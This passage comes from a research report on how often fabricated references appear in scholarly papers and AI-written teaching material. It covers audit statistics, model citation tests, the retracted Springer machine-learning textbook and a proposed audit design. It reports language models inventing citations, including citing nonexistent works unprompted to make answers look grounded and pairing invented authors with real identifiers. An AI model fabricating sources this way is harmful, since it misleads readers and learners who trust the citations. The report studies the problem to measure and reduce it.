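Every automatic checker misses some fabricated references and flags some real ones, so the share it flags is a mixture:

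flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98.5% flags 60 of 2,000 references, or 3%. The true rate is 0.015 / 0.885, or about 1.7%, which means about 34 of the references are fabricated. The checker catches 31 of those, and its other 29 flags are false alarms.

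When fabrications are rare, specificity affects the estimate far more than sensitivity does. The same 60 flags would give an estimated rate of 2.8% if specificity were 99.5%, but zero if it were 97%, because false alarms would then account for all of them. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 70% only raises the estimate from 1.7% to 2.2%. If the formula gives a negative rate, the checker is probably raising fewer false alarms on this collection than the auditor assumed.

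The accuracy figures must therefore come from similar documents and use the same definition of a bad reference. RefChecker would flag half of a collection that contained no fabrications if it raised false alarms at the rate found in Badalova and Mayr's test. Russinovich and colleagues used the same tool with a narrower definition and counted fewer than 1% of references as bad in most cases. An auditor of programming courses could not safely use either figure.

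It is better to measure the checker's errors in the collection itself, by having a person check some of the references it flagged and some of those it passed. Suppose they check all 60 flags and confirm 31, then check 200 of the 1,940 passed references and find no fabrications. The true share among passed references could still be as high as about 1.5%, an upper limit found by dividing three by the sample size. That would mean another 29 fabrications, nearly doubling the total. Checking only the flags therefore gives a minimum rate, and finding out how far above it the true rate might be requires a larger sample of passed references.

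### References in the same document

References in the same document are not independent, because the same people compiled them, usually in the same way. If a model wrote one entry from memory, it probably wrote others that way too. The usual formulas for sampling error do not account for this dependence.

Fabricated references are strongly clustered in biomedical papers. *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), reports an audit of about 2.5 million papers that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. If those references were spread at random, only about three papers would have two or more. But 246 papers had at least three, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a CIDRAP news report on the audit. Differences in the length and date of the papers could explain only a little of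 this clustering.

Statisticians allow for such clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of references drawn from each document, and ρ measures how much more alike references in the same document are than references in general (0 means no more alike, 1 means identical). If ρ is 0.1, a sample of 2,000 references, with 40 from each of 50 documents, has a design effect of 4.9 and gives about as much information as 410 independent references. For a rate near 1.7%, this increases the margin of error from about 0.6 percentage points to about 1.3. Drawing five references from each of 400 documents lowers the design effect to 1.4 for the same amount of checking. Sampling more documents and fewer references from each is nearly always better.

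An auditor who doesn't know ρ can draw new samples of whole documents from the existing sample thousands of times and see how much the estimate varies. İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% for the AI surveys, which matches the standard result for independent references. But 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so the interval is probably too narrow. Without those two papers, the estimate would have been about 0.02%.

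### Counting the excess over the baseline

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had too many references to check by hand, so in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* they measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its pre-2023 baseline. They used 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), and from a 10% random sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

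Their matching had several stages:

1. A search for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of references.
2. The model GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which reduced it to 1.54%.
4. A lookup in Google Scholar rescued references that had a clearly matching record there, or whose title several papers had cited.

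The share of references left unmatched was roughly constant until late 2022. Manual inspection suggested that these early cases were mostly formatting faults and works missing from the databases. Zhao and colleagues subtract this baseline from the later figures and treat the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references had gone unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% did now, they would estimate that 0.4% of current references were hallucinated, but they could not identify which ones.

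This subtraction is closely related to the correction formula. If almost none of the references in the early papers were fabricated, the share that went unmatched is the checker's false-alarm rate. Because it is measured on the kind of document under study, there is no need to borrow a specificity from elsewhere. However, the subtraction doesn't account for fabricated references that the matching wrongly accepted, so its estimate is too low if there are many. The fourth stage accepts some of them by design, because it treats a fabricated reference that has spread to several papers as a real work.

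The method assumes that the baseline would have stayed level without language models. If authors had begun to cite more works that the databases lack, for example, the unmatched share would have risen anyway. Figures from Sakai and colleagues allow a rough test of how much this matters. At the language-processing conferences they studied, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 3.8 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, from 14.3% to 18.1%. The share with a fabrication confirmed by hand rose by 2.3 points, from 0.28% to 2.59%. The second rise may be an underestimate because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt, but the gap suggests that some of the additional unmatched references are not fabrications.

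Other evidence does link the excess to language models. The excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

By August 2025, the estimated rate of hallucinated references had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. SSRN had the highest rate but only about 767 hallucinated references that month, compared with about 8,140 in PubMed Central, which is far larger. If the trends continued until December, the four sources together gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

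The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz and colleagues also found their sharpest increase then, and suggest that the delay reflects the months a paper spends in review before publication. Review time can't be the whole explanation, because the rise came just as late in preprints, which appear without that wait. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the rise came from AI search tools and research assistants, which can assemble a reference list on their own.

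### How the bad references are spread

Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many sound ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a handful of careless authors cannot account for the increase. Their evidence is weaker for SSRN, where the same shares rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points, so manuscripts with at least half their references unmatched make up a sizeable part of the problem there.

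This is compatible with the clustering in biomedical papers. Most affected papers have one or two fabricated references, but a paper with one is still far more likely than average to have another.

Authors who cited unmatched works had published less than others in their field. On arXiv, they had 62% fewer earlier papers than a matched comparison group, and solo authors and small teams cited unmatched works at higher rates than large teams. Hallucinated references tend to name prominent researchers, so a well-known name is not evidence that a reference is sound. When an author in a hallucinated reference matched a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

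### What review catches

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. In August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults, since they were not auditing reference lists. An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references still passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects.

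Journals also failed to remove most hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. The highest-impact journals had lower rates and the lowest-impact journals had higher ones, with no steady trend in between.

The 85.3% figure covers only preprints that ended up in a journal, so it doesn't show that journals miss 85% of the fabricated references they receive. Editors may have rejected other preprints because of their references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for that reason. It also quotes the head of Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker,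 as saying that the checker flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published papers. Editors therefore seem to reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

The share of references that match no real publication but already have a Google Scholar entry has risen steeply since 2024 in all four sources. As these entries become more common, the baseline method will become less sensitive, because its final stage relies on Google Scholar.

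### Audits that checked individual references

Topaz and colleagues took a narrower approach, which lets them name the references they consider fabricated. They collected the references from every paper added to the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026, and kept only those with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each work it lists. That left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references. Most of the excluded 23% were to websites, books and reports.

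A program compared each reference with the record under its identifier and flagged mismatches. Filters and a language model removed those that looked like formatting problems, such as an informally shortened title. A reference counted as fabricated only if PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar all lacked the title. Three reviewers examined 500 of the results and judged 91% of the reported fabrications correct. They did not measure how many fabrications the program missed.

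About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. Tay notes that the audit separately reports the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 to 56.9 over the same period. Review articles had a rate 57% higher than other papers. The cause of any one fabricated reference is uncertain. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, which sell manuscripts, as another source.

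*Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, in equal numbers from five large publishers. Grounded AI's program ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and Naddaf and Quill's team checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were real, and the remaining 13 publications were unclear.

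Applying 65 in 4,000 to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives the estimate of more than 110,000 with invalid references. Sampling error alone allows a range of about 90,000 to 145,000. The calculation assumes that other publishers resemble the five in the sample, but smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references. It also assumes that the unchecked publications had no invalid references, although the program had flagged a few hundred more as carrying some risk. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too low.

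*Testing Our Foundations* comes closest to technical teaching in subject, although it covers research on computing education, not teaching material. The study searched 5,225 papers published since 2021 and narrowed 113,588 references to 464 candidates. Hand checks confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026, and one paper contained seven of the references. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large computing education conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when seven papers (2.3%) were affected. With so few papers affected, the percentage could easily change a good deal from one year to the next.

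Of the 73,968 references that matched no record in the library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, the study deliberately followed up only the 904 that seemed to cite a computing education venue. It would therefore have missed fabricated references to other journals or to books.

### Why the figures differ

| Audit | Collection | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
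| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Unmatched titles beyond the baseline | 0.27% of references |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, early 2026 | Titles in no database, among references with a PubMed identifier | 0.36% of papers (1 in 277) |
| İlter | 50 AI surveys | Fabrications confirmed by hand | 0.14% of references |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | Works that did not seem to exist, in the 100 most suspicious publications | about 1.6% of publications |
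| *Testing Our Foundations* | One education conference, 2026 | References with verifiably false details | 2.3% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences, 2025 | Missing works, or at least two wrong details | 2.59% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Missing works or largely wrong authors, at least two per paper | about 5% of papers |

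Much of the variation comes from the unit, and the first two rows look similar only because they use different ones. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or 0.013% of references, given about 39 eligible references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive a few months earlier is about twenty times as high.

The main reason is probably that the Topaz audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if a person or program had attached another work's identifier to it. Fabricated references without one were part of the excluded 23%. Zhao and colleagues had no such restriction, but their excess may include some real works. The Topaz figure is best read as a minimum, and the true rate in PubMed Central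 probably lies between the two estimates.

Definitions account for more of the variation. Of the 30 cases in *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 combined a real title with false authors, and some of those also had a false venue or year. Under the definitions used here, those 17 are corrupted references and the other 13 are fabricated. Sakai and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues also include some corrupted references in their counts, while Zhao and colleagues check only titles and would treat most corrupted references as sound.

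The rate also varies by field and date. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than elsewhere. Rates have been rising so fast that two audits a year apart should find different rates. In the conferences that Sakai and colleagues studied, the share of affected papers grew ninefold between 2024 and 2025.

### Does the count ignore what matters?

These audits count a fabricated reference in a passing remark the same as one that supports a paper's main conclusion. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Topaz audit "simplistic" for this reason in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik argue that fabricated references are serious when references serve as data, as in a review article, where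 an invented source is invented evidence. In other cases a bad reference may change nothing. Naddaf and Quill describe a dentistry paper whose authors used ChatGPT to find sources and cited a garbled version of a real preprint. One of them said the error did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it.

Machine learning researchers had a similar argument after an analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with a hallucinated reference. They debated whether the conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. In a sarcastically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) mocks the idea that the references are not necessarily a big deal.

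Topaz accepts the distinction for penalties. In one paper, 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Topaz would retract papers whose conclusions depend on such references, but thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, would retract the paper in either case because they hold authors responsible for all of it.

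The objection is a weak criticism of counting, though. Two people working independently can check whether a work exists and usually agree, whereas judging how much a reference matters means reading the whole paper. Even an unimportant fabricated reference shows that the authors did not open that source and may not have opened others. The objection is stronger against treating the count as a measure of harm. An auditor can address that by recording whether a claim depends on each confirmed fabrication, which takes little time because there are few of them.

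Hosseini also objects that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate or biased, but not wholly invented, may be the bigger problem. This objection is harder to answer because none of these audits counts unsupported citations. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

### Applying this to teaching material

The sampling design, the correction formula and the allowance for clustering apply to courses and textbooks without change, but the rates do not. Zhao and colleagues argue that fabricated references are likely to be more common outside science, which they consider close to the best case because it has good indexes, strong citation habits and several layers of review. This is a reasonable inference, but they measured only scientific writing.

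Some findings about research papers suggest that fabricated references may be more common in teaching material. Solo authors had higher rates, and many tutorials have a single author and no reviewer. Review articles, which textbooks resemble, had a higher rate than other biomedical papers. But a tutorial may cite only two or three sources, so the share of tutorials with at least one fabricated reference could be lower than the share of research papers, even if each reference were more likely to be fabricated.

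The rate probably depends most on how carefully the author checks the references. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-generated references were hallucinated, according to the studies that Zhao and colleagues cite. They regard such figures as an upper limit for published papers, since authors catch some of the errors. Nobody catches the errors in a course that is generated and published unread, so its rate may be closer to the experimental ones.

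The fabrication rate also depends on the model. *Citing Less Critically (2026)* had six models supply the missing citations in the same 63,944 passages. About 30% of GPT-5.1's citations and 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's went unmatched in Dimensions, a scholarly database. Another model with web search then checked 100 unmatched titles from each and judged 28% of GPT-5.1's and 73% of Haiku's to be fabricated. The rest were real works that the matching had missed or whose titles were inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives a fabrication rate of roughly 8% for GPT-5.1 and 44% for Haiku, a fivefold difference, although the unmatched shares differed only twofold. An auditor of AI-written courses therefore can't estimate the fabrication rate by multiplying the unmatched share by a factor measured on another collection.

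The baseline method is also harder to use on teaching material. It needs a large set of similar documents from before 2023, and few course sites keep dated versions of their pages. Many of the references are web links, which stop working with age. An audit that tested links today would find more dead ones in a 2019 tutorial than in a 2025 tutorial, even if every page had existed when the author cited it. The baseline would then be too high and could hide a real increase. Comparing successive editions of the same textbook avoids some of these problems, if the auditor searches for the cited works in catalogues and web archives instead of testing the links.

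## What has been found in AI-written textbooks, courses and tutorials

Researchers have often tested the references that language models write on request, but hardly anyone has counted fabricated references in published teaching material. Error rates in the tests range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the prompt and the definition of an error. The evidence on published material consists of a few books in which someone happened to notice fabricated references. Searches in late 2026 for an audit of AI-written courses, tutorials or open textbooks found none.

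### References written from memory

The GHOSTCITE study includes the test closest in subject to technical teaching. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt required 10, 20 or 30 references in a machine-readable format. The study counted 50.3% of 331,809 references as errors because their titles had no close match in the databases or on the web.

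| Model | Released | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | June 2025 | 71.9% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | April 2025 | 78.6% |
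| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 94.9% |

The subject mattered nearly as much as the model. The average error rate was 28.8% in language processing and 80.2% in digital libraries. Even for DeepSeek, the most accurate model overall, error rates ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a category for miscellaneous topics. Errors were also much more common among references with recent dates, affecting 27.6% of those dated 2000 and 98.8% of those dated 2025. References in tutorials on new software may therefore be especially unreliable.

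In half of the requests, Xu and colleagues switched on web search and told the model to reason step by step. This made no consistent difference. The models may not have searched much, since *CiteAudit* found that models told to search often didn't.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten small and mid-sized models without web search on topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing. The prompt asked for at least eight papers and told the model to cite only those it was confident existed. Error rates still ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

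Naser regards more than half of these errors as probably real papers cited with wrong details. Naser's program scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a real paper, and counted it as hallucinated if it scored below 80. The probably real papers are those that scored between 65 and 79. Only 6% of the hallucinated references resembled nothing in the databases. Across all ten models, the error rate was 41.7% with the cutoff at 80 and 17.4% with it at 65.

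The wording of the request also affected the error rate. The models in Naser's study made errors in 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for the most important papers on a topic. Both figures are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, so the overall rate must include other requests, probably ones in which the model chose papers from a supplied list. If so, the rates for individual models underestimate how often those models make errors when writing references from memory.

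Two models appear in both studies, and their error rates varied considerably with the test. DeepSeek-V3.1's was 14.2% in the first study and 28.9% in the second, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 45.8% in the first and 33.5% in the second.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues published the newest large test of scholarly references, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, in September 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They counted a response as fabricated if its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, which is close to this report's definition.

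Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated and 14.9% were correct in every field checked. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% fabricated and 31.8% fully correct. The fabrication rates may be higher than for ordinary text, because 50 of the passages came from places in published papers where the reference was fabricated, and some of those passages may have no suitable real source.

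Fabrication rates differ between models partly because some models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0%. A refusal is better than a fabricated reference for anyone writing a course, but a comparison of models needs both figures.

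The smallest model from each developer consistently produced the fewest verifiable references, and Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its references. This could matter for mass-produced teaching material because small models are cheap to run.

Results from before 2025 are a poor guide to current models, but tutorials that the older models wrote may still be online. Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

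### References written with sources at hand

Models make different mistakes when they can search the web. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. The models received the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and had to write the full reference in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists. Because every paper existed, the test mainly measured corrupted references.

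Of the references, 50.9% were correct in every field. Of the individual fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were invented. Accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models searched for nearly all of the recent ones. The scoring checked only the first author's surname, and requiring all the surnames to match would have lowered the accuracy of the author field from 90.7% to 79.6%.

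Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, seem to fabricate few sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 identifiers that agents cited while working on biomedical questions and found that about 0.7% did not exist. For one model, GLM-5.1, the share was about 15%, mostly clinical trial numbers it had supplied from memory. The agents also cited real papers that were wrong for the claim, so checking only whether sources exist would overstate the accuracy of their citations.

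Models almost never fabricate references when they only have to choose from records they are given. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the supplied records, and five of the eleven models had no such citations.

However, models may go beyond the supplied sources if the task demands it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) had GPT-5.2 draft text on topics that were missing from its sources. The model fabricated 34 of 135 citations (25.2%), and in 27 of those it attached invented authors to the identifier of a real paper. When a rule limited the drafts to the supplied sources, GPT-5.2 and an older model produced 168 citations and fabricated none. The difference is large, although the test used only three drafting scenarios.

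### The models of late 2026

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested in its headline of 28 November that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The best new models do rarely fabricate citations in at least one area, Thai law. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models legal questions and checked every section of law they cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 cited one nonexistent section out of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one out of 3,692. The rate of nonexistent sections was 0.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra.

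Laws are easier to cite correctly than papers. A country has far fewer laws than there are papers, and sections of a law are numbered in order, so a guessed section number often exists if the law's name is right. Weaker models still invented many citations. The 33 models together produced 19,815 nonexistent citations, most of which named a law that does not exist. Two small models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, produced most of the invented laws.

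A much smaller November 2026 test on scholarly sources, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had Claude, Codex and Google's NotebookLM write literature reviews and compared them with a set of 102 articles. The tools' mistakes included wrong page numbers and wrong titles for real articles, and NotebookLM altered seven quotations. In a search excluded from the comparison, NotebookLM also reported a nonexistent article with the DOI of an unrelated paper.

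No one seems to have published fabrication rates for scholarly references that the flagship models of late 2026 write from memory. The rates are probably well below the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for models from earlier in the year, but this is a guess based on the legal results and the general trend.

### Citations that nobody asked for

Most of these tests used prompts that requested references, but somebody who asks a model for a tutorial may not mention them. Naser examined 3,030 explanations written by models that had been told not to cite any papers, and none contained a formal citation. Naser reports that models never cite unprompted, but these explanations don't show what models do when the prompt doesn't mention citations.

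Models sometimes cite papers without being asked to. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models unsolved mathematics problems and found that they often cited papers to make their answers look well grounded. In a test of 500 problems, 38% of responses from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking cited at least one work that appeared not to exist. The share fell to 7% with a second prompt, which told the model to attempt the problem and point out any steps it could not complete. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged which citations were fabricated, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

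Models may cite less in an introduction to Python than in work on unsolved mathematics, because an easy lesson has no gap in an argument for them to cover. Testing this requires having them write lessons.

### Why published text should have lower rates

Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for published text. One reason to do so is that human checking can catch fabricated references before publication. Another is that in many tests the model can't search the web and must give a full list of references, while an author can search and stop at three good sources.

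Invalid references are much rarer in published papers than in tests of models. About half of the references that models wrote for Xu and colleagues were wrong, but the same team confirmed only 739 invalid references among 2.2 million in conference papers, or 0.03%. The true rate could be higher, because the team hand-checked only 400 of the references its program had accepted. It found no errors, but a sample of that size still allows for an error rate of up to about 0.75%. Human checking explains only part of the gap between tests and papers, since people wrote most of the published references without a model.

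In two chemistry courses at the University of Michigan, students wrote essays with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own U-M GPT, and had to verify every reference the chatbot suggested. According to the university library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, 47% of 456 references still had at least one fabricated element. This was usually the year, issue or volume, so many were corrupted references to real papers. The library's account doesn't specify the model versions or whether the models could search the web.

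A librarian had warned the students about fabricated references and taught them how to check, and students reported that checking often took more than an hour. Even so, 49% of their final reports contained fabricated references, so instructions to check are not enough. Checking may still have helped, because the 49% is a share of reports and can't be compared directly with the 47%, which is a share of references. Only 58% of the real references were relevant to the essay.

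### The case of *Mastering Machine Learning*

The best-documented case in technical teaching is *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, a 257-page textbook that Springer Nature published in April 2025 and that cost $169. Its author, Govindakumar Madhavan, founded the company SeaportAi and has produced about 40 video courses and 10 books.

The case began when Google Scholar alerted a researcher that the book had cited him. His name was on several references to works that did not exist. He contacted the news site Retraction Watch, whose journalists checked 18 of the book's 46 references. *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that two-thirds of those 18 did not exist or had substantial errors.

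Three other researchers confirmed problems with references to their work:

- Dimitris Kalles had not written the work that the book attributed to him.
- Yehuda Dar had co-written the paper in question, but it was a preprint and had never appeared in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, as the book claimed.
- Aaron Courville is a co-author of the real textbook *Deep Learning*, but the section that the book cited does not seem to exist.

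The first of these is a fabricated reference and the other two are corrupted.

Springer Nature requires authors to declare any use of AI beyond basic copy editing, and the book contained no declaration. Madhavan did not answer when asked whether a language model had written any of it, and said it is hard to tell reliably whether text is AI-generated. The references look AI-generated, but nobody has publicly proved it.

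Readers had accessed the book 3,782 times by 26 June, according to a later Retraction Watch story. On 2 July, Yung En Chee, an ecologist at the University of Melbourne, asked the university's library to suspend access to the book, and the library removed it from the catalogue by 14 July. Springer Nature took down the book's web page and confirmed that it would retract the book.

Springer Nature retracted the book in August 2025. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations*, the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references (54%) and no longer had confidence in the book. The number of fabricated references is unknown.

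The journalists had already found 12 of those 25 among the 18 references they checked, so the publisher found 13 more in the remaining 28. That is 46%, compared with the journalists' 67%. The difference may be chance, or the journalists may have started with the references that looked most suspicious. Either way, their sample would have been a poor estimate for the whole book.

### Other books

A second Springer Nature book, *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI*, is more a guide to ethics than a technical textbook. For The Times' *Publisher under fire after 'fake' citations found in AI ethics guide* (2025), computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac ran two of its chapters through a reference checker called BibCheck. At least 11 of 21 references in one chapter and 8 of 11 in the other were untraceable. One reference in the book was to the "Harvard AI Journal", which does not exist.

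Nathan Camp of New Mexico State University also examined the book and found that six other chapters seemed accurate. Each chapter had different authors, so the errors probably depended on how particular authors worked. Anyone auditing an edited book should therefore check each chapter separately, because a few references drawn from the whole book could easily miss the bad chapters.

After the machine learning book was retracted, the research integrity specialist Michał Wójcik wrote a Python script to look for similar cases. In October 2025, it identified several more books with nonexistent citations, according to Retraction Watch (2026). The article does not explain how the script works or how many books Wójcik searched, so the result doesn't show how common such books are.

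The same article gives the number of investigations that Springer Nature carried out into its books:

| Year | Book investigations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 124 |
| 2023 | 207 |
| 2024 | 217 |
| 2025 | 210 |
| 2026, to mid-April | 81 |

These investigations cover many kinds of problem, including plagiarism, duplicate submissions, doubtful authorship and faulty images. Their number rose sharply in 2023 and then hardly changed until 2025, while fabricated references in research papers increased rapidly. The number of investigations is therefore a poor guide to how many books have fabricated references.

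The 210 investigations in 2025 equal about 1.4% of the roughly 14,500 books that Springer Nature published that year, but this is not the share of its books that are faulty. Some investigations presumably concern older books, and some may find nothing wrong.

### Why tips do not give a rate

Tips can't be used to calculate a rate, because people report only the books that look bad, not how many they checked and found to be sound.

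The books that people report are also unusual. People noticed the machine learning book because one of its fabricated references named a living researcher who received Google Scholar alerts. There would have been no alert if the references had named only invented people, or if Google Scholar had not indexed the book. Many self-published books and online courses probably trigger no alert for one of these reasons.

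Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) describes another case, in which an ecologist reading a 2024 book tried to look up a study on rewilding and could find no record of it. Most readers of an introductory textbook have less reason to look up its sources and are less likely to recognise a fake.

The number of tips also depends on publicity. Retraction Watch received several tips about other books after its first story, and then asked readers for more. Reported cases could therefore increase because more people are looking for them.

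A list of accusations can overstate the number of books with fabricated references because some allegations may not hold up, even while many other such books go unnoticed. For example, Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case involving allegedly hallucinated references in the book *The AI Paradox*, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

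### Courses, tutorials and self-published books

Evidence about fabricated references is most limited for the training material that is easiest to generate. There seems to be no representative count for online courses, open textbooks or programming tutorials, and probably none for self-published technical books or the output of course generators, which are programs that produce a whole course from a short description.

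The closest studies can't be used to estimate the rate of fabricated references in AI-written tutorials, because each covers a different kind of writing. *Testing Our Foundations* covers research papers about teaching computing, which go through peer review. Wiki Education checked encyclopedia articles, which have to follow Wikipedia's rules. The Michigan essays were coursework by students who knew that the references might be fake.

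### What an audit would involve

An audit could cover four kinds of English-language technical teaching material published since 2023: open textbooks, courses on commercial platforms, free tutorials, and self-published books. The auditor could sample the books and courses at random from catalogues. For tutorials, the auditor could sample pages at random from Common Crawl and keep those that teach a technical skill.

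Sampling 400 documents with references from each group would give a useful estimate. If 5% of the sampled documents in a group had at least one fabricated reference, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. If none did, the true share would probably be below 0.75%. The auditor should also record how many documents had no references.

After drawing the sample, the auditor would record each document's date, any declaration of AI use, and its result from an AI-text detector. This would show whether fabricated references are more common in documents that a model probably wrote.

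A program can check web links automatically by searching the Wayback Machine, as in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). That paper labels a link as probably fabricated if the page does not exist and has no saved copy, and as "unknown" if the link fails for another reason.

The program should also retry failed lookups. The first version of the *OpenBioRQ* audit treated temporary database failures as missing records, which made it overstate fabrication more than tenfold.

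Checking references by hand is the main cost. In the GHOSTCITE audit, it took roughly one hour per flagged reference, assuming the sixteen assistants worked on it full time. The budget below is based on that figure and on assumptions of 15 references per document, 10% of them flagged, and wages of $30 an hour.

| Task | Amount | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the documents | 1,600 documents | 300 hours | $9,000 |
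| Automatic lookups | 24,000 references | | up to $2,000 |
| Checking flagged references | 2,400 references | 2,400 hours | $72,000 |
| Checking a sample of passed references | 3,000 references | 250 hours | $7,500 |

The total is about $90,000. The share of flagged references is the least certain assumption, and the cost would rise quickly if the program flagged most manuals and blog posts. A pilot of 400 tutorials with five references each would test that assumption, producing about 200 flags and costing around $10,000.

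A separate experiment could measure how current models cite references when they write lessons. Researchers would give several models and course generators the same 200 topics, from basic programming to new software libraries. They would request each lesson twice, first without mentioning references and then with a list of further reading, and check every reference. The model fees would probably be small, since Xu and colleagues spent only about $800 to request some 375,000 references. The results would show how often models cite unprompted, and comparing them with the audit would show how many fabricated references authors remove before publication.

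## Writing and correcting teaching material so that its sources are real

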